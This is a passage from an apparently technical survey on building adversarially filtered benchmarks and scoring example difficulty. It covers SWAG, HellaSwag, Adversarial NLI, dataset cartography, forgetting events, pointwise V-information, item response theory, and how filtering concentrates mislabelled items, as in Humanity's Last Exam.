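How far the examples transfer depends on the definition. Basart counts examples as transferring if an unseen model does not perform significantly better on them than the model used for filtering. By this standard, they clearly transfer to DenseNet-121 and the older networks. The result is less clear for the stronger models tested. ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, a modified version called Res2Net-152 scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision Transformer without convolutions, scored 28.2%. All three scores are far below 90%,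 but 28% is also far above 2%. The weaknesses were widely shared but not universal, and models trained on much larger image collections have since done far better.

Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether the examples stay hard for a model trained on others like them. When they trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the rest remained below 2%. This comes close to the standard that Zellers and colleagues set for an adversarial dataset. But 80% of the dataset is only about 30 pictures per class, which may be too few to learn much from.

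A companion dataset, ImageNet-O, tests whether a classifier can detect that a picture belongs to none of its classes. The researchers took a larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. A *Tyrannosaurus rex*, for example, looks a lot like a triceratops, which is one of the standard classes. After a manual check, 2,000 pictures remained.

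To score a model, they ranked these pictures together with ordinary ones by how unsure the model was. They then measured how well the ranking put the foreign pictures first, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 16.7% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one. ResNet-50 got 16.2%, so its confidence didn't help tell the two groups apart. DeiT-base reached only 24.8%.

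### Wrong answers from a language model

A question in SWAG consists of a video caption, the start of the next caption, and four possible endings. The correct ending usually comes from the real next caption. Wrong endings written by people would reflect the writers' habits, as they did in SNLI, so Zellers and colleagues had a small language model generate 1,023 endings for each caption and used an adversarial filter to choose among them. The filter changes which endings go with a question but not the endings themselves.

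It starts by assigning some of the generated endings to each caption and then repeats these steps:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the adversary on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, find the easy distractors, meaning generated endings that the adversary scores below the real one.
4. Replace up to two of them per question with unused endings that the adversary scores higher.
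5. Stop when the adversary's accuracy no longer falls.

Unlike AFLite, which shrinks the dataset with every round, this procedure keeps every question and makes it harder. It therefore needs many more candidate endings than it keeps. At the end, nine of the 1,023 endings remained for each caption.

Zellers and colleagues deliberately used an adversary that could detect only style. It combined four simple models that used features such as the ending's length, its words, and the probability a language model assigned to it. They reasoned that these features should have no bearing on what happens next in a video, so removing whatever the models could predict would not harm the task. This avoids the problem that AFLite has on SNLI, where its features also encode legitimate information. The adversary's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Filtering against the model based on length and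 probability alone was not enough to achieve this.

Crowd workers then saw the real ending beside five generated endings that had survived the filter. They ranked the real one first or second 74% of the time, and the researchers dropped it as a correct answer in the remaining cases. The workers also rated a third of the generated endings "likely", although these were meant to be wrong answers. After the first 1,000 questions, agreement between workers seemed high enough to use one worker per question. The dataset of 113,000 questions cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

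The majority vote of five workers was right on 88% of the finished questions, while the best model, ESIM with ELMo word vectors, was right on 59%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle cues probably remained, since the adversary had used only the style of the second sentence. BERT, released soon afterwards, scored 86.7%.

*HellaSwag* investigates what BERT had learned. Given only the endings, without the first caption, BERT still got 74.8% right, where guessing would give 25%. When the caption was kept but the words within each ending were shuffled, its accuracy fell by less than ten points. With both changes, it got 60.4% right, slightly more than the best earlier model got with the full question in its proper order.

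The researchers conclude that BERT had mostly learned to detect the style of machine-written text. That is likely, but these tests don't quite prove it, because a model could also reject some wrong endings through crude common sense. One of SWAG's wrong endings has a cook stirring "the dough into a kite", which is absurd in any context and almost as suspicious with its words shuffled. Either way, a model that does so well without the context is doing little to work out what follows from the scene.

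Another experiment showed that the generator was at fault. The researchers ran the filter again on endings generated the way SWAG's were, with the large version of BERT as the adversary. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however many endings the filter replaced. When they generated the endings with GPT, an early OpenAI language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. A better adversary alone could not have fixed SWAG, because BERT could recognize almost every wrong ending in the pool.

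### How HellaSwag repaired the procedure

The HellaSwag dataset therefore uses GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the adversary. It again draws on video captions and adds passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. After filtering, BERT's accuracy on the WikiHow passages settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, because the generator has more chances to make detectable mistakes in a longer text. Longer endings are also easier for people to judge, so the researchers chose two sentences as a compromise between endings that were too easy for BERT and endings that were too hard for people.

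BERT's low accuracy on the filtered video captions came partly from faulty answer choices, so low accuracy alone is not reliable evidence of difficulty. Straight after filtering, BERT scored 25.5%, about the level of chance, but people scored only 60%, because many of the endings the filter had chosen as wrong answers were reasonable continuations. Over several rounds, workers marked realistic endings and the researchers replaced them, keeping only the 25,000 contexts with the highest agreement. Human accuracy rose to 94%, while BERT's roughly doubled, to 51.7% on the test set. The WikiHow examples needed much less repair, since people scored 93.5% on them before the checks.

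People scored 95.6% on the whole dataset of 70,000 questions. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best of the models tested even though the filter had targeted it, and ESIM with ELMo scored 33.3%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag's validation questions and only 28% on the WikiHow part, which is close to guessing. The longer WikiHow texts would make any transfer from SWAG difficult, but a model that had learned general common sense from SWAG should have kept more of its advantage.

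The researchers also estimated how hard the dataset would be for future models by filtering with a weaker adversary and testing with a stronger one. When they filtered WikiHow with BERT-Base, BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters, scored 63%, compared with about 41% when it was the adversary itself. The smaller adversary had still made the questions harder than the purely stylistic one did. The paper proposed building a new version of the dataset with the best available generator and adversary whenever models solve the old one. Language models have since caught up with people on HellaSwag, as they did on SWAG.

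### People writing against a model

In Adversarial NLI, crowd workers rather than a generator wrote the hypotheses, aiming for ones that a classifier would mislabel. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability that the classifier gave to each label and could adjust the next attempt. If the classifier got the label wrong, the worker explained why they thought it had failed, and other people checked the label. Nie and colleagues paid a bonus for every error that this check confirmed.

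In one example, a worker had to write a statement entailed by a passage about the assassination of a Mexican journalist. The worker wrote that another individual "laid waste to" him, and the classifier labelled the statement "neutral". The worker's explanation, which is only a guess, was that the classifier did not recognise the phrase.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each with a stronger adversary than the last. The first was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second, they used RoBERTa and added the first round's examples and a fact-checking dataset to the training data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers could not learn to exploit the quirks of one copy. For the third, they added the second round's examples to the training data and drew passages from news, fiction, speech transcripts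 and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT-Large | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies, more training data |
| Examples collected | 19,000 | 47,000 | 103,000 |
| Sentences that produced a verified error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

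The change of passages is probably why the third round looks no harder for the writers than the second. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of verified errors kept falling, to 6.9%, and each one took the writers 337 seconds to find. Over all three rounds, the writers spent nearly five minutes on average per verified error, or roughly 1,300 hours for about 16,000 errors, not counting the checkers' time.

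The development and test sets contain only verified errors, so the first round's adversary necessarily scores zero on that round's test set. In the later rounds, the random choice among copies made a higher score possible, but the adversaries still got only about 20%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. The workers had evidently found weaknesses that the copies shared. Some of these were specific to RoBERTa, though. A BERT model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 28.9% on the second round, while a RoBERTa model with the same training data, normally the stronger of the two, scored 25.4%. Using such a test to rank models is therefore unfair to those in the adversary's family.

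Models can also learn the habits of the people who write the examples. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test set, so that no model could learn those workers' style from the training data. RoBERTa trained on all three rounds got 53.7% on the full test set but 49.7% on the part that the reserved workers had written. Their sentences don't seem to have been harder in themselves, because RoBERTa trained without any of the new data scored about the same on both, at 31.1% and 31.4%. The gap appeared only after training on the other workers' sentences, so about four points of the 53.7% probably reflect familiarity with how those people write.

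In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, an online platform that made this kind of collection an ongoing service. People could write examples against a live model for tasks including NLI, question answering and hate-speech detection, and organisers could start a new round when a better model became available. Unlike a fixed dataset, the test can be updated as models improve. However, scores from different rounds are hard to compare, because the examples, the writers and the target model may all have changed.

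### Language models as writers and adversaries

Since people are slow and expensive, researchers have also tried to automate the writing. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) used GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to write examples meant to fool a given classifier. They identified the words in each sentence that most influenced the classifier's decision, then trained GPT-2 to reconstruct the sentence from those words and the classifier's label. To produce new examples, they gave GPT-2 the influential words with the label reversed, which makes it more likely to write sentences whose meaning conflicts with the label those words suggest.

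Crowd workers judged 89% of the NLI examples from the best version natural, compared with 57% and 64% for two methods that swap words in existing sentences. But the best version's examples fooled the target classifier only 27% of the time, compared with 57% and 33% for the word-swapping methods. GPT-2 generated the sentences, but people still had to determine the correct label of every example because a sentence's meaning did not always match its intended label.

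Language models now also serve as the adversary. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-level questions, screened out submissions that leading language models could answer. Unlike BERT in HellaSwag, these general-purpose models were not trained on the task.

### Searching an unlabelled pool

All of these procedures compare a model's answer with a label, even if only a provisional one. A hospital that wants to test a diagnostic classifier on its own scans may have thousands of unlabelled images and a doctor who has time to examine only fifty. Labelling a random fifty would give a rough estimate of accuracy but could easily miss rare errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. These may be the most dangerous errors, because people are unlikely to double-check them.

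Early attempts to find such errors paid people for each one they could find, while later ones had an algorithm choose which examples to label. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, object that the algorithms counted any mistake above a fixed confidence, typically 65%, as a success. A classifier that is 70% sure should be wrong 30% of the time, so a search can score well just by picking the least confident predictions above the line. They compare the number of errors found with the number to be expected from the confidence of the chosen predictions:

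SDR = (errors found) / Σ (1 − p̂)

Here p̂ is the classifier's confidence in each prediction that the search selected, and SDR stands for "standardized discovery ratio". If someone labels 50 images that were each classified with 90% confidence, the expected number of errors is five. Finding five gives a ratio of 1, which adds no information beyond the confidence itself, while finding 15 gives a ratio of 3.

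Their own search borrows a tool from research on adversarial perturbations. For each image x, an algorithm looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier M switch its answer. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. It begins with a heavily altered picture that already receives a different label and moves it back towards the original in small random steps, keeping the different label throughout. The search then compares the size of the remaining change with what is typical for predictions of the same confidence:

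AdvDist(x) = MAE(x, A(M, x)) − F(p̂)

A(M, x) is the altered image, and MAE is the average difference between its pixels and those of the original. F(p̂) is the typical difference at confidence p̂, taken from a curve fitted to the whole pool. A strongly negative value means the prediction is more fragile than its confidence suggests. A person then labels the original versions of the images with the lowest values, so the altered images are used only for selection.

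Bennette and colleagues tested this on three two-class problems with known faults. In one, they trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs after removing all the black cats from its training pictures. They ran each search 1,000 times, with 2,000 images in the pool and a limit of 50 labels. Before searching, they adjusted each classifier's confidence on validation data so that ordinary overconfidence wouldn't account for the results. In the cat and dog test, their search found errors at about four times the expected rate in the first 20 labels, and at more than twice the expected rate across all 50. The rival searches found errors at about the expected rate. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or against light backgrounds, which fits a training set without black cats.

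The rate fell as the search went on, so the method is best suited to a small budget. It also found fewer errors in total than labelling the least confident predictions above 65%, so labelling those is the better choice for someone who just wants many mistakes. Finding the smallest change takes many queries to the classifier for every image in the pool, which could be expensive if the classifier belongs to a company that charges per query. It is still unclear how well the search would find faults that nobody had planted, or work with hundreds of classes.

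### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Suitable when | Requirements | Main cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter gathered examples, as in ImageNet-A | Roughly labelled material is plentiful | A trained adversary and people who know the classes well | Months of manual selection, with about one dragonfly picture in 1,000 kept | Only failures remain, so accuracy does not carry over to ordinary inputs |
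| Replace generated wrong answers, as in SWAG and HellaSwag | The task is multiple choice and the right answers are known | A strong generator as well as a strong adversary | Repeated training and human checks, about 20 cents per question for SWAG | Models may learn to detect generated text, and some "wrong" answers are reasonable |
| Have people write against a model, as in Adversarial NLI | Existing material lacks the failures of interest | A live model, writers and independent checkers | Nearly five minutes of writing per verified error | Writers' habits, and a focus on the weaknesses of one model family |
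| Search an unlabelled pool for confident errors | Labels are scarce and confident errors are costly | The model's confidence and many queries to it | Expert time for each label, with fewer surprises as the search goes on | A small sample of fragile predictions that cannot be used to estimate accuracy |

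## Scoring difficulty from a model's training history

Most of the filters described so far score an example by whether a trained model gets it right. This is almost useless for examples a large network has trained on, because the network eventually fits nearly all of their labels, including many wrong ones. It is more informative for new examples, but still doesn't distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake. AFLite gets a finer score by training many small classifiers. An ordinary training run also provides finer information, with almost no extra computation, because the network goes through the data several times. The network gets some examples right immediately and keeps getting them right, switches between right and wrong on others, and never gets a few right.

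### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, reduced this record to two numbers per example. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, they noted the probability pₑ that the model gave to the example's recorded label. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities over E epochs, and variability is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ

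σ = √[ (1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ − μ)² ]

Confidence here always refers to the recorded label, so a model that is sure of a different answer has low confidence in this sense. Here are three examples over five epochs:

| Example | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 | Easy-to-learn |
| B | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
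| C | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Hard-to-learn |

A single right-or-wrong score would describe B poorly, because in a two-class task the model would get B wrong if training stopped after the third epoch and right if it stopped after the fourth.

A data map plots every example, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Easy examples gather at the top left, hard ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. This shape is partly a result of arithmetic. Probabilities with mean μ can't have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)), so only examples with middling confidence can appear at the far right. The regions have no fixed borders, and Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples and took the top third. The method is still in use. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) draws data maps for human-written and machine-written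 examples in English, Spanish and French.

Example A seems to fit a pattern that the model learned early, probably because many other examples share it. The numbers don't indicate whether the pattern is legitimate. A contradiction that the model identifies from the word "nobody" could have the same training history as one it identifies by comparing the two sentences.

Example B seems ambiguous from the model's training history, but people may find it clear. When Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their map of SNLI with the annotators' individual labels, they found that annotators agreed more on examples where the model's confidence was higher. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. The ambiguous region also contains some mislabeled examples. In one pair, a mother is feeding two babies, and the hypothesis that she is giving her children carrots is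 labeled "contradiction".

Example C suggests a wrong label, since the model settled on another answer and kept it. One hard-to-learn SNLI pair is labelled "entailment" even though its premise describes a group of men in a blue car and its hypothesis is that one woman is driving it. But a correctly labelled example can produce the same flat line if it is of a rare kind or if a shortcut misleads the model. Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, mapped 58,000 Romanian sentence pairs that they had labelled automatically from linking phrases such as "in other words". They found most pairs from the two smallest classes, contrastive and entailment, in the hard-to-learn region, and they take this as a sign of wrong labels. Those classes make up under 7% of the training data, however, and a model tends to give a rarely seen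 label a low probability even where it is correct.

### Training on one region

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on four datasets, mapped them, and then trained new copies of the model on a third of each. They tested these copies on held-out examples from the same dataset and on an out-of-distribution test. The out-of-distribution test used older questions of the same type for WinoGrande, hand-written diagnostic pairs for SNLI and MultiNLI, and passages with added distracting sentences for QNLI. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then out-of-distribution accuracy, in per cent.

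| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data beat training on the full dataset on all four out-of-distribution tests, by 1.6 to 2.2 points, and lost at most one point in distribution. The gains are small, and some are uncertain. WinoGrande's out-of-distribution test has only 424 questions, so 1.6 points is about seven questions, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs. The QNLI result is the most reliable, with over 5,000 test examples and little variation between runs. The method saves no training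 time at first, because making the map requires training on the full dataset.

On WinoGrande the researchers also tried other ways of choosing a third of the training data. A model trained on AFLite's selection scored 76.8% in distribution and 86.6% out of distribution, better than one trained on a random third but worse than one trained on the ambiguous third. Training on the highest-confidence third gave 69.4% and 83.9%, both worse than random.

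Training still required some easy examples, so a filter that discards all of them can leave a dataset from which a model learns nothing. When the researchers trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, it never did better than chance, even after restarts. Training on random subsets of the same sizes failed only at 1%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training succeed, and in-distribution accuracy was then higher than with a random subset. Out-of-distribution accuracy was no better than with a random subset, though, and too many easy examples lowered performance again.

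*Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) reports a small replication with DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa. Training on the ambiguous third of SNLI gave 88.9% on SNLI's test set, close to the 89.8% from the full data, but training on the hard-to-learn third gave only 58.6%. Bishnu and Gondoputro call this test set out-of-distribution, but it comes from the same collection as the training set, so the replication supports only the in-distribution half of the original finding. They suspect that mislabelled examples caused the hard-to-learn third's low score. Mislabelling can't fully explain it, since RoBERTa-large reached 91.8% when trained on its own hard-to-learn third of the same dataset. A weaker model produces a different map, and bad labels may also harm its training more.

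### Detecting flipped labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the link between low confidence and wrong labels by flipping 1% of WinoGrande's training labels. They chose easy examples, whose original labels were probably right. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence, and some had higher variability. A linear classifier using only confidence separated flipped from clean examples perfectly on a balanced test. One using only variability had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70%.

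This was an easy test, because a reversed answer to an easy question is an obvious error. Real annotators more often make mistakes on difficult examples, where the model's confidence is low even when the label is correct. The researchers therefore ran the classifier on the original datasets, where it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training examples. Two of them relabelled a sample without seeing the official labels and found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others. For WinoGrande they report 67% against 13%, but they also describe a sample of 50 flagged questions when the classifier had flagged only 31, so the SNLI figures are safer to rely on. Even in SNLI, about a quarter of the flagged examples had sound labels, so deleting all 15,000 would remove several thousand valid hard examples.

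### Forgetting events

An older score uses the same history but considers only whether each prediction was right. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a step at which the network misclassifies an example it classified correctly at the previous step. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never forgets it afterwards. Example B above has at least one forgetting event. Example C has none because the network never learned it, so Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if they had been forgotten infinitely often.

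Testing every example after every update would be far too slow, so they check each example only when it comes up in training. Their count of forgetting events is therefore a lower bound, and it depends on how often they check. On SNLI, *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) found about 26% more examples with no forgetting events when checking every 500 updates instead of every 50. Generative models don't give each example a label that can be marked right or wrong, so *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions* (2025) counts an example as forgotten when its loss rises back above a small threshold.

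Across five training runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST were unforgettable, compared with only 31.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same fixed way, the unforgettable share fell to 75.3%. The shuffled pictures contain the same information, but the shuffling destroys local patterns, such as strokes, that convolutional networks rely on. Difficulty therefore depends on both the example and the model.

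When the researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, those pictures were forgotten most often, and none was unforgettable. But adding heavy visual noise without changing the labels produced a similar pattern of forgetting, so a high forgetting count doesn't show whether a picture is mislabeled or unreadable.

Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the fewest forgetting events and still trained a network to about the same accuracy, whereas accuracy fell quickly when they removed pictures at random. Removing blocks of more frequently forgotten pictures reduced accuracy more, but the loss shrank again for the most forgotten pictures, probably because some of them were mislabelled.

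The score worked less well on WinoGrande. When Swayamdipta and colleagues used it to choose a third of the data, out-of-distribution accuracy was 84.8%, slightly below what training on a random third gave. One reason may be that they trained RoBERTa for only six epochs, compared with 200 for Toneva's CIFAR-10 network. If the count uses one check per epoch, an example can be forgotten at most three times in six epochs.

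### Pointwise V-information

A model can give a label high probability just because the label is common. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, correct for this by measuring how much the input helps. V stands for a family of models, such as everything BERT can become through further training. They train one member of the family, g′, on the dataset as usual. They train another, g, on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string ∅, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of a held-out example with input x and label y is

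PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

PVI is measured in bits. Suppose three labels are equally common and g′ gives the correct one a probability of 0.92. The PVI is then 1.46 bits. At a probability of 0.50 it is 0.58 bits, and at 0.04 it is −3.06. A negative value means that the label frequencies alone give the correct label a higher probability than the model does with the input. If 90% of a dataset has the same label, a probability of 0.92 for that label yields only 0.03 bits, because g would give it 0.90 without the input.

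The empty-input term also helps with rare classes. Entailment pairs make up 2.2% of the Romanian training data. If a model gave the entailment label a probability of 0.20 on one of these pairs, its confidence in cartography's sense would be low, but the PVI would be about 3.2 bits because the input had raised the probability ninefold.

The average PVI over a dataset estimates its V-usable information, which, unlike ordinary mutual information, depends on what the model can extract. Encrypting a text preserves its information but makes most of it unusable to BERT, much as shuffling the pixels did for the digits.

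Researchers can also compute the score after altering the input or removing part of it. On SNLI, the full input gave BERT-base between 1.06 and 1.31 bits on average, depending on the label. Shuffling the words reduced this by less than 0.1 bits, and the hypothesis alone gave about 0.55 to 0.59 bits, roughly half the total. On a hate speech detection dataset, about 50 offensive words accounted for 0.49 of the 0.72 bits that BERT could use.

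Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten SNLI test examples with the lowest PVI for BERT-base. In one, "a woman is laughing" is labeled as entailing that she is not laughing, which is clearly wrong. In another, "women are enjoying table tennis" is labeled as entailing that they are playing ping pong. That label is obviously correct, but its PVI of −8.7 means that BERT-base gave it a probability of less than one in a thousand. The mislabeled example has a similar PVI, −7.9, so the scores don't distinguish the bad label from the model's real failure.

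### Comparing the scores

| Score | Examples scored | Training required |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and variability | Those the model trains on | One run on the full data |
| Forgetting events | Those the model trains on | One run, or several for a steadier count |
| PVI | Held-out examples | Two runs, with and without inputs |
| AFLite's predictability score | Held-out examples, over many random splits | One large network, then many linear classifiers |

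Whether the model has trained on the example matters most for oddities such as the cocoon among the monarch butterflies. A network that trains on the cocoon in every epoch can memorise it, so its confidence rises and the picture may look merely ambiguous. A classifier that never trains on it will probably keep getting it wrong. Held-out scores are therefore closer to how a model performs on new data, but PVI scores only the held-out examples. Scoring a whole training set this way requires splitting it into parts and training again for each one.

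Difficulty scores from a model's own training data mostly agree. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) computed a range of these scores on CIFAR-10, averaging most over 40 training runs. All the rank correlations between scores were above 0.6, and a single common component accounted for about 85% of the variation. The comparison included forgetting events and average accuracy over training, but not PVI or AFLite. Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear where cartography's variability fits, and they suspect a second component would appear for held-out examples.

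There is some evidence linking the two kinds of score. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and a memorisation score. EL2N is the size of the model's error on a training example, and the memorisation score measures how much the chance of a correct answer rises when the example is in the training set. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cartography's three regions have distinct ranges of average PVI. The WinoGrande experiment compared the performance of models trained on AFLite's selection with that of models trained on the ambiguous third, which doesn't show how many examples the two sets shared.

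Individual scores can be unreliable even when averages agree. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 97.6% between forgetting counts from two sets of five runs. But when Kwok and colleagues compared two such sets, the typical picture's rank differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset. Between 5% and 20% of the pictures were in the upper half of one ranking and the lower half of the other. The harder examples, which a filter is meant to find, generally varied more.

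Combining scores doesn't solve the noise problem. Kwok and colleagues found that the scores' common component was about as noisy as a typical single score. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages seven hardness scores and describes the result as more robust. The average may well cover more kinds of difficulty, but extra training runs would probably do more to make the ranking stable.

Difficulty scores also depend on the choice of model. Kwok and colleagues found that the difficulty of many pictures changed significantly when they switched architectures. For most types of score, the scores of eight of the most sensitive pictures were enough to identify which of two architectures had produced them. PVI scores from different language models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from which the models extracted less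 information. The broad order of difficulty can still be stable. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between pairs of answers, in a consistent order across ten runs.

### Item response theory

Outsiders usually can't observe the training of a commercial language model, so they have no history to score. Item response theory, borrowed from educational testing, uses the answers of many finished models instead. Its two-parameter form gives the probability that model m answers item i correctly:

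P = σ( aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and θₘ is the model's ability. The difficulty bᵢ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and the discrimination aᵢ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With b = 1 and a = 2, models of ability 0, 1 and 2 succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, respectively. A fitting procedure estimates all the abilities and item parameters together from the table of answers.

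The average failure rate is simpler, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) objects that it ignores how capable the failing models are. Suppose half of all models fail each of two questions. If the weaker half fails the first and the stronger half fails the second, both have the same failure rate, but the first is an ordinary question and the second probably has something wrong with it. The paper estimates difficulty for 25 benchmarks from 12 models, with up to 32 attempts per question.

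Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a larger model to the answers of 114 language models on 20,986 items:

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) · σ( aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ) )

The floor cᵢ allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling dᵢ, which the three-parameter version omits, is the success rate a model approaches as its ability increases. A hard question with a sound answer key has a high b and a d near 1. A low d means that strong models keep missing the recorded answer, either because the key is wrong or disputable or because the question is too hard for all of them. The method is useful for auditing benchmarks because it can reveal faulty answer keys. Before fitting, Land and Bikel dropped the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer, since these carry no information about relative ability.

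An item also reveals little about a model that is almost certain to fail it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the model being tested. An adversarial filter collects items that its adversary fails, so these items may measure a somewhat stronger model better than they measure the adversary.

The method depends on a panel of models instead of a single one. Land and Bikel chose theirs so that no two models got nearly the same examples right and wrong, since near-copies would in effect be counted twice. The basic formula also places every model on a single scale of ability, so it can't represent a weakness confined to one family, such as the RoBERTa-specific failures that writers found for Adversarial NLI.

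## Separating wrong and ambiguous labels from real failures

A wrong label nearly always makes the model's answer count as a failure, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the filtered set than of the original pool. The increase depends mainly on the model's accuracy.

### How a filter concentrates wrong labels

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 examples, 30 are mislabelled. If the adversary model gets 92% of the 970 sound examples right, it fails on about 78 of them. If its own mistakes match the bad label on 5% of the mislabelled examples, it is marked wrong on the other 95%, which adds 28 or 29 failures. The filter keeps these failures, about 106 examples, and 27% of them are mislabelled, compared with 3% of the pool.

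In general, if a share q of the pool is mislabelled, the model counts as wrong on a share m of those examples, and its error rate on sound examples is e, then

mislabelled share of the filtered set = q·m / (q·m + (1 − q)·e)

With q = 3% and m = 95%, the share rises steeply as the model improves:

| Accuracy on sound examples | Real failures kept | Mislabelled examples kept | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
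| 80% | 194 | 28.5 | 13% |
| 92% | 78 | 28.5 | 27% |
| 97% | 29 | 28.5 | 49% |
| 99% | 10 | 28.5 | 75% |

A stronger adversary model therefore leaves a higher share of bad labels in the filtered set, because the number of bad labels stays the same while the number of real failures falls. Keeping only the examples that several models fail has a similar effect. If two models were each 92% accurate and made their mistakes independently, they would share only about six failures on correctly labelled examples, and 81% of the filtered set would be mislabelled. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 27%.

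The calculation treats wrong labels as random errors. If the training data contains the same systematic mistake as the test data, the model may learn to reproduce it, and the filter will discard some of the wrong labels as easy. Filtering also does little to concentrate wrong labels when the model fails almost everything. If the model is only 10% accurate on correctly labeled examples, the filter removes so few of them that the filtered set has about the same share of wrong labels as the original pool.

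### The selection rule of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, was exposed to this problem from the start. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, attracted partly by a $500,000 prize pool. Each question was first tested on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts.

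Suppose 3% of those attempts had a wrong answer key and 95% of the faulty ones defeated the models. About 2,000 of the 13,000 questions, or 15%, would then be faulty. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real starting rate and some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. But it shows that contributors who rarely made mistakes could still have produced a pool with many faulty questions. An honest mistake in the key is also one of the easiest ways to beat a model, and contributors could earn money and co-authorship by beating it.

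Reviewers with graduate degrees then reduced the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and experts approved 2,500 for the public exam and others for a private set. This may not have removed most of the faulty keys, because *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to spend more than five minutes verifying a question. Many of the questions need graduate-level knowledge of a narrow topic, so five minutes is often too short to check the answer.

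### Audits of the exam

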